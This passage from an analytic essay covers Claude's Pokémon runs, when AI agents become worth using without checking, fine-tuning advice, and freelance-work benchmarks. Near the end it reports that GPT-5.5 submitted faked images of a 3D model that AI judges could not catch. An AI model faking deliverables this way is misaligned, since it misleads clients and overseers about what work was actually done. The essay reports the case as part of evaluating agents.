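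For comparison, Hu ran the same model on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which is set mostly in a different region. In 763 turns and three attempts, it never got past the first route. Hu concludes that the model plays well where it remembers the game in detail. That is plausible, but there was only one run of each game. Crystal also has coarser graphics than FireRed, so poor vision could explain part of the difference. The model also didn't recall everything in FireRed. It bumped into a ledge on the first route, found the gap, wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downwards, and had no trouble with them again.

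All this weakens Hershey's claim about training, but it affects successes more than failures. A model that finishes the game may have remembered the way, but one that spends four days trying to get into the fourth gym has failed despite knowing exactly who runs it. Hershey told Brinkmann that part of the fun was seeing Claude explore something for the first time, and that he wanted to keep the project as a way to see how it handles unfamiliar environments. A game that Claude has never read about would suit that aim better than Pokémon Red. Hu proposes a version of Pokémon with a changed map, where a model relying on memory would go the wrong way.

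### His forecasts

Hershey was right when he told The Information that 3.7 Sonnet would probably not finish the game. He worried about the Safari Zone because Claude had been bad at finding the shortest path in Mt. Moon. The Safari Zone was hard for Opus 4.5, the first model to get there, which needed eight times as many steps as in Mt. Moon, but Silph Co. and the ruined mansion were far harder. Finding the shortest path mattered little because a player who runs out of steps can pay to go in again, and Opus 4.5 searched the area methodically and kept good notes. It left behind an item it needed for Victory Road, but later realised this and used its notes to go back for it.

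Brown also asked whether finishing the game would be a sign that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Penn laughed and said they would be a lot closer, and Hershey said it would "definitely make me question some things". When Opus 4.7 finished, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* described the model as somewhat smarter than the previous two, but not a big leap. Finishing the game had sounded dramatic in February 2025, but earlier runs had already shown most of the improvement by the time it happened.

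In April 2025, Hershey told Engadget that he didn't know how useful the game would remain as a test inside Anthropic. He thought Claude might gain a "small, tiny set of skills", finish the game and make the test uninteresting. He also thought he might keep learning from it, because he didn't yet understand what would make the next model good. Continuing was worthwhile for another year because each obstacle exposed a different weakness. Now that Fable 5 has finished FireRed from screenshots alone, there is little help left to remove to make the test harder.

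## From the game to agents that do paid work

Hershey's job is to help companies build agents with Claude, and he draws on the game to explain why their agents fail or suddenly start to work. The job also gives him a stake in his answers, because he is recommending what Anthropic sells when he predicts that agents will spread quickly in some field or advises companies to rent a general model instead of training their own.

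### When people stop checking

Hershey told MLOps Community that agents become useful quite suddenly because of the effort it takes to check their work. When an agent gets something wrong, its user has to find out what it did and where the mistake was, and by then "you may as well have done it yourself". Even one small mistake at the end of a long task has this effect if it happens so often that the user has to check every time. Once the user rarely needs to check, the agent saves nearly all the time the work used to take.

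His example is coding. He used AI to write code throughout his first year at Anthropic, but at first he pasted the results in and poked at them until they worked. He dates the change to October 2024, when Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and coding agents went from "a cute thing" to something really good. Bolt.new, a coding agent that ran on Claude, is one case of the growth he means. It reached $4 million in annualised revenue within four weeks of its launch, according to the notes to a Latent Space episode from that time, *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer Use, and Building SOTA Agents*.

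To test the argument with invented figures, suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an agent's version takes 45 minutes and catches every error, and redoing a bad version takes the full hour. The table shows the average working time per task, with the damage from uncaught errors counted as working time.

| Agent's error rate | Check everything | Check nothing, an error costs 10 hours | Check nothing, an error costs 1,000 hours |
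|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57 minutes | 2 hours | 200 hours |
| 5% | 48 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| 1% | 46 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

For a user who checks everything, a much better agent saves only 11 minutes more than a poor one. If an error loses the user 10 hours, the user should stop checking once the agent fails less than about once in 12 tasks, which is Hershey's threshold. The average time per task then falls quickly as the agent improves. But if an error loses 1,000 hours, as a bad clause in a contract might, the user should keep checking until the agent fails less than about once in 1,300 tasks. An agent that is right 99% of the time would still need checking, and would save 14 minutes in the hour. Hershey's claim that "more often than not" the user doesn't need to check is too loose for work like that.

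Code is also an unusually easy case, because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test, while a faulty contract looks just like a sound one. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) describes agents from a company called Mixus that draft contract changes for lawyers but cannot send anything on until a person has approved it. It also discusses rubber-stamping, where lawyers approve work they haven't properly read. A firm whose lawyers do this saves time by skipping the check, whether or not the agent is good enough to justify skipping it.

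In coding, some teams have gone further than Hershey described. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, the independent developer Willison estimates that he no longer types about 95% of the code he produces. He adds that StrongDM, a security software company, has stopped reading its code altogether, and that testing now holds teams up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents Anthropic staff worked with interactively were putting in six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Each task may need less checking than in 2024, but there are so many more tasks that people's attention still limits how much gets done.

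### One missing skill

Hershey also claims that a very small gap in a model's abilities can prevent it from doing a whole line of work. A model might understand a company's finances well and still be useless at filling in a spreadsheet because it clicks on the wrong cell. When the next model clicks on the right one, it can do the job. Someone chatting with the two models would barely notice a difference, and he thinks this is why people so often underrate a new release.

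Simple arithmetic supports his point. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at 19 steps of a 20-step job but only 10% of the time at the other, and one failure spoils the job, it finishes about 8% of the time. Raising the weak step to 95% lets it finish 78% of the time, although its average success rate per step rises only from 95% to 99%. The calculation assumes that the agent can't notice a failed step and try again, and that there is only one weak step. With three, fixing one would barely raise the completion rate.

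This is also why he wouldn't say which field would follow coding. He said he had about as much information as anyone could and still found it hard to predict. His hunches were that long legal tasks might get a lot better and that spreadsheet work was probably further off but would matter enormously. He also mentioned that colleagues had worked on accounting in the past. Otherwise he described only a general pattern: a model comes out, a start-up finds within a month or so that its product now works, and everyone starts talking about it. That forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong because it names neither the field nor the model.

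### Prompting before fine-tuning

Although his own team worked on fine-tuning, Hershey told MLOps Community that most companies should avoid it. He first asks customers who want to fine-tune how much they have tried to improve their prompts. A developer can change a prompt and rerun even a large set of tests in about ten minutes, while collecting data and retraining takes far longer. If the model lacks knowledge, the developer can usually add it to the prompt, for example by using a search system to fetch relevant documents.

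In his view, fine-tuning mainly takes up people's time. It needs the right data, and it can damage abilities the model already had. He said he had put a lot of data into "the machine learning box" and had seen models get worse more often than better.

The most common reason for fine-tuning is to make a small, cheap model imitate a large one, and this is the use Hershey doubts most. It works, and Brinkmann knew of someone who had cut costs by about 90% that way. But Hershey pointed out that Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about as well on benchmarks as Claude 3 Opus had roughly eight months earlier, for what he estimated was a tenth of the cost, so customers got the same saving without fine-tuning.

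Hershey acknowledged that they had to pay the higher price while they waited. A company that finishes its own small model in two or three months gains perhaps six months of savings before the cheaper model arrives. A $1 million project that cuts the bill by 90% would pay for itself only if the company was spending more than about $185,000 a month on the large model. Even then, Hershey would ask what else those engineers could have built.

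The argument also depends on prices continuing to fall that steeply for the same quality. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a 20% price cut, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, for models better than the ones they replaced. This differs from the Haiku comparison, in which a small new model caught up with a large old one.

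Hershey does think fine-tuning is useful in some cases. It can teach a model to follow an unusual output format, to read a kind of document it has rarely seen, or to sort text into categories, and he has seen a decent number of companies succeed at this. He spends most of his own time on the much harder job of making an already strong model better at a particular task. He calls this research, with no guarantee that a given set of data will help, and recommends it only where the last 5% of performance decides whether a product works. By his own reasoning about thresholds, that last 5% could matter a great deal. But the next general model may provide it without any fine-tuning, and he has said that nobody can tell when that will happen.

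Customers who follow this advice keep paying Anthropic for its general models, so Hershey has an interest in giving it. But Brinkmann had just held a round table with Nvidia on fine-tuning, where participants also said they had gained more from better prompts than from fine-tuning, with much less effort.

### The Decoder interview

Seven months later, Hershey discussed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Verge's Decoder podcast. According to one summary of the interview, which paraphrases him throughout, the model worked for 12 hours without help to build a clone of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The clone included artifacts, the panel where Claude displays documents and small programs it has made. Another summary of the episode mentions a chat application that took 30 hours.

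These were probably two projects. Field, in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, describes the 30-hour one as a chat app like Slack or Teams, with about 11,000 lines of code, whereas Claude.ai is a site for talking to a model. The durations are less certain than the products, because TBPN Digest (2025), summarising an interview with Hershey's colleague Alex Albert, reports that Anthropic rebuilt its own front end in 20 to 30 hours. That could be a longer attempt at the Claude.ai clone, or a mix-up with the other app. Anthropic chose to talk about these successes, and they don't show how often such runs fail. Checking the code from a run is also a big job. At 500 lines an hour, reading the Slack-like app's code would take 22 hours.

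Hershey thought the model worked well because it took on small pieces of work instead of one grand plan. He also found it less inclined to flatter and more willing to disagree, which made it feel more like a colleague. That willingness matters on long tasks, because an agent that accepts a mistaken instruction may spend hours carrying it out.

Hershey was much less positive about agents' use of screens. They still had trouble with complicated interfaces, and his example of an odd failure was again a particular cell in a spreadsheet. According to Field, Sonnet 4.5 was more than three times as good at using a browser and computer as Anthropic's technology of a year before. If so, these specific failures remained even after a large general improvement. In the same interview, Hershey gave another reason why coding was ahead: AI companies are full of software engineers, who build and refine the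 tools for their own work. That is an alternative to his threshold argument, or at least an explanation of why coding reached the threshold first.

Hershey had named law as a possibility in the earlier interview, but he was surprised that such a traditional profession moved so fast. He attributed this to the amount of case law and other material that lawyers have to read. In July 2026, LawNext (2026) introduced an interview with Mark Pike, who leads Anthropic's legal product, with the claim that lawyers had become Claude's most active power users. Pike has a product to promote, but the trend it describes fits Hershey's hunch.

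It fits his threshold less well, because legal errors have serious consequences and lawyers still have to check the work. But checking probably takes less work in legal research than he assumed for agents in general. Finding the one relevant judgment among thousands may take days, while reading it to confirm the agent's claim takes perhaps half an hour. An agent can be worth using long before anyone trusts it if its answers are much quicker to check than to produce.

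According to the summary, Hershey called the model a meaningful step that could change what software engineers do, but the summary gives no forecast from him of how many engineers companies will need. A year later, Wilmers and colleagues found some of that change at Anthropic. The company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy than on the ability to implement things. On safety, Hershey kept to the company's general position that building smarter and safer models serves businesses, consumers and governments.

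### Freelance work in 2025 and 2026

Later that month, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), a test much closer to paid work than Pokémon. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

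The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and Sonnet 4.5 on 2.1%. Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280 out of a possible $143,991. These results agree with the Decoder summary, which says that agents were not ready for widespread, complex work lasting several days. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the top score had risen to 16.1% by July 2026, achieved by Fable 5.

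The harness and spending limit changed along with the model. Fable 5 worked in a harness where a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. It could also spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models. As with Pokémon, nobody can tell from these scores alone how much of the improvement came from the model.

The failures in the 2025 study only partly support Hershey's point about small gaps. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, a minor fault that can ruin otherwise decent work. But 46% were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, so a small improvement such as learning to click on the right cell would not have saved most of these projects. Many agents also couldn't check their own work, particularly when that meant inspecting a building design or playing a game they had made.

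The index also reports how long checking takes, which is far less than Hershey assumed. The judges needed 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether to accept a piece of work. They had the professional's version to compare it with, which a real client would not, and they didn't have to repair anything. But even if a client needed an hour, an agent that succeeded 16% of the time on an 11.5-hour project would save about 50 minutes on average. An agent that usually fails can therefore be worth trying, but only if it is cheap to run. If the project costs $200, those 50 minutes are worth about $15, and running Fable 5 could cost ten times that.

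However, someone still has to inspect the work itself. 新智元 reports that AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by nearly three times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

The index measures accepted work, not how many clients hire agents, so it can't show whether use explodes once agents pass a threshold. It also leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client. The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, where they have to gather context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, reached the standard Epoch expects of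 an employee. An agent can therefore do most of a job and still leave a person to finish it, as Hershey's spreadsheet example suggests, though the unfinished part may be much larger at Epoch than the single cell in his example.
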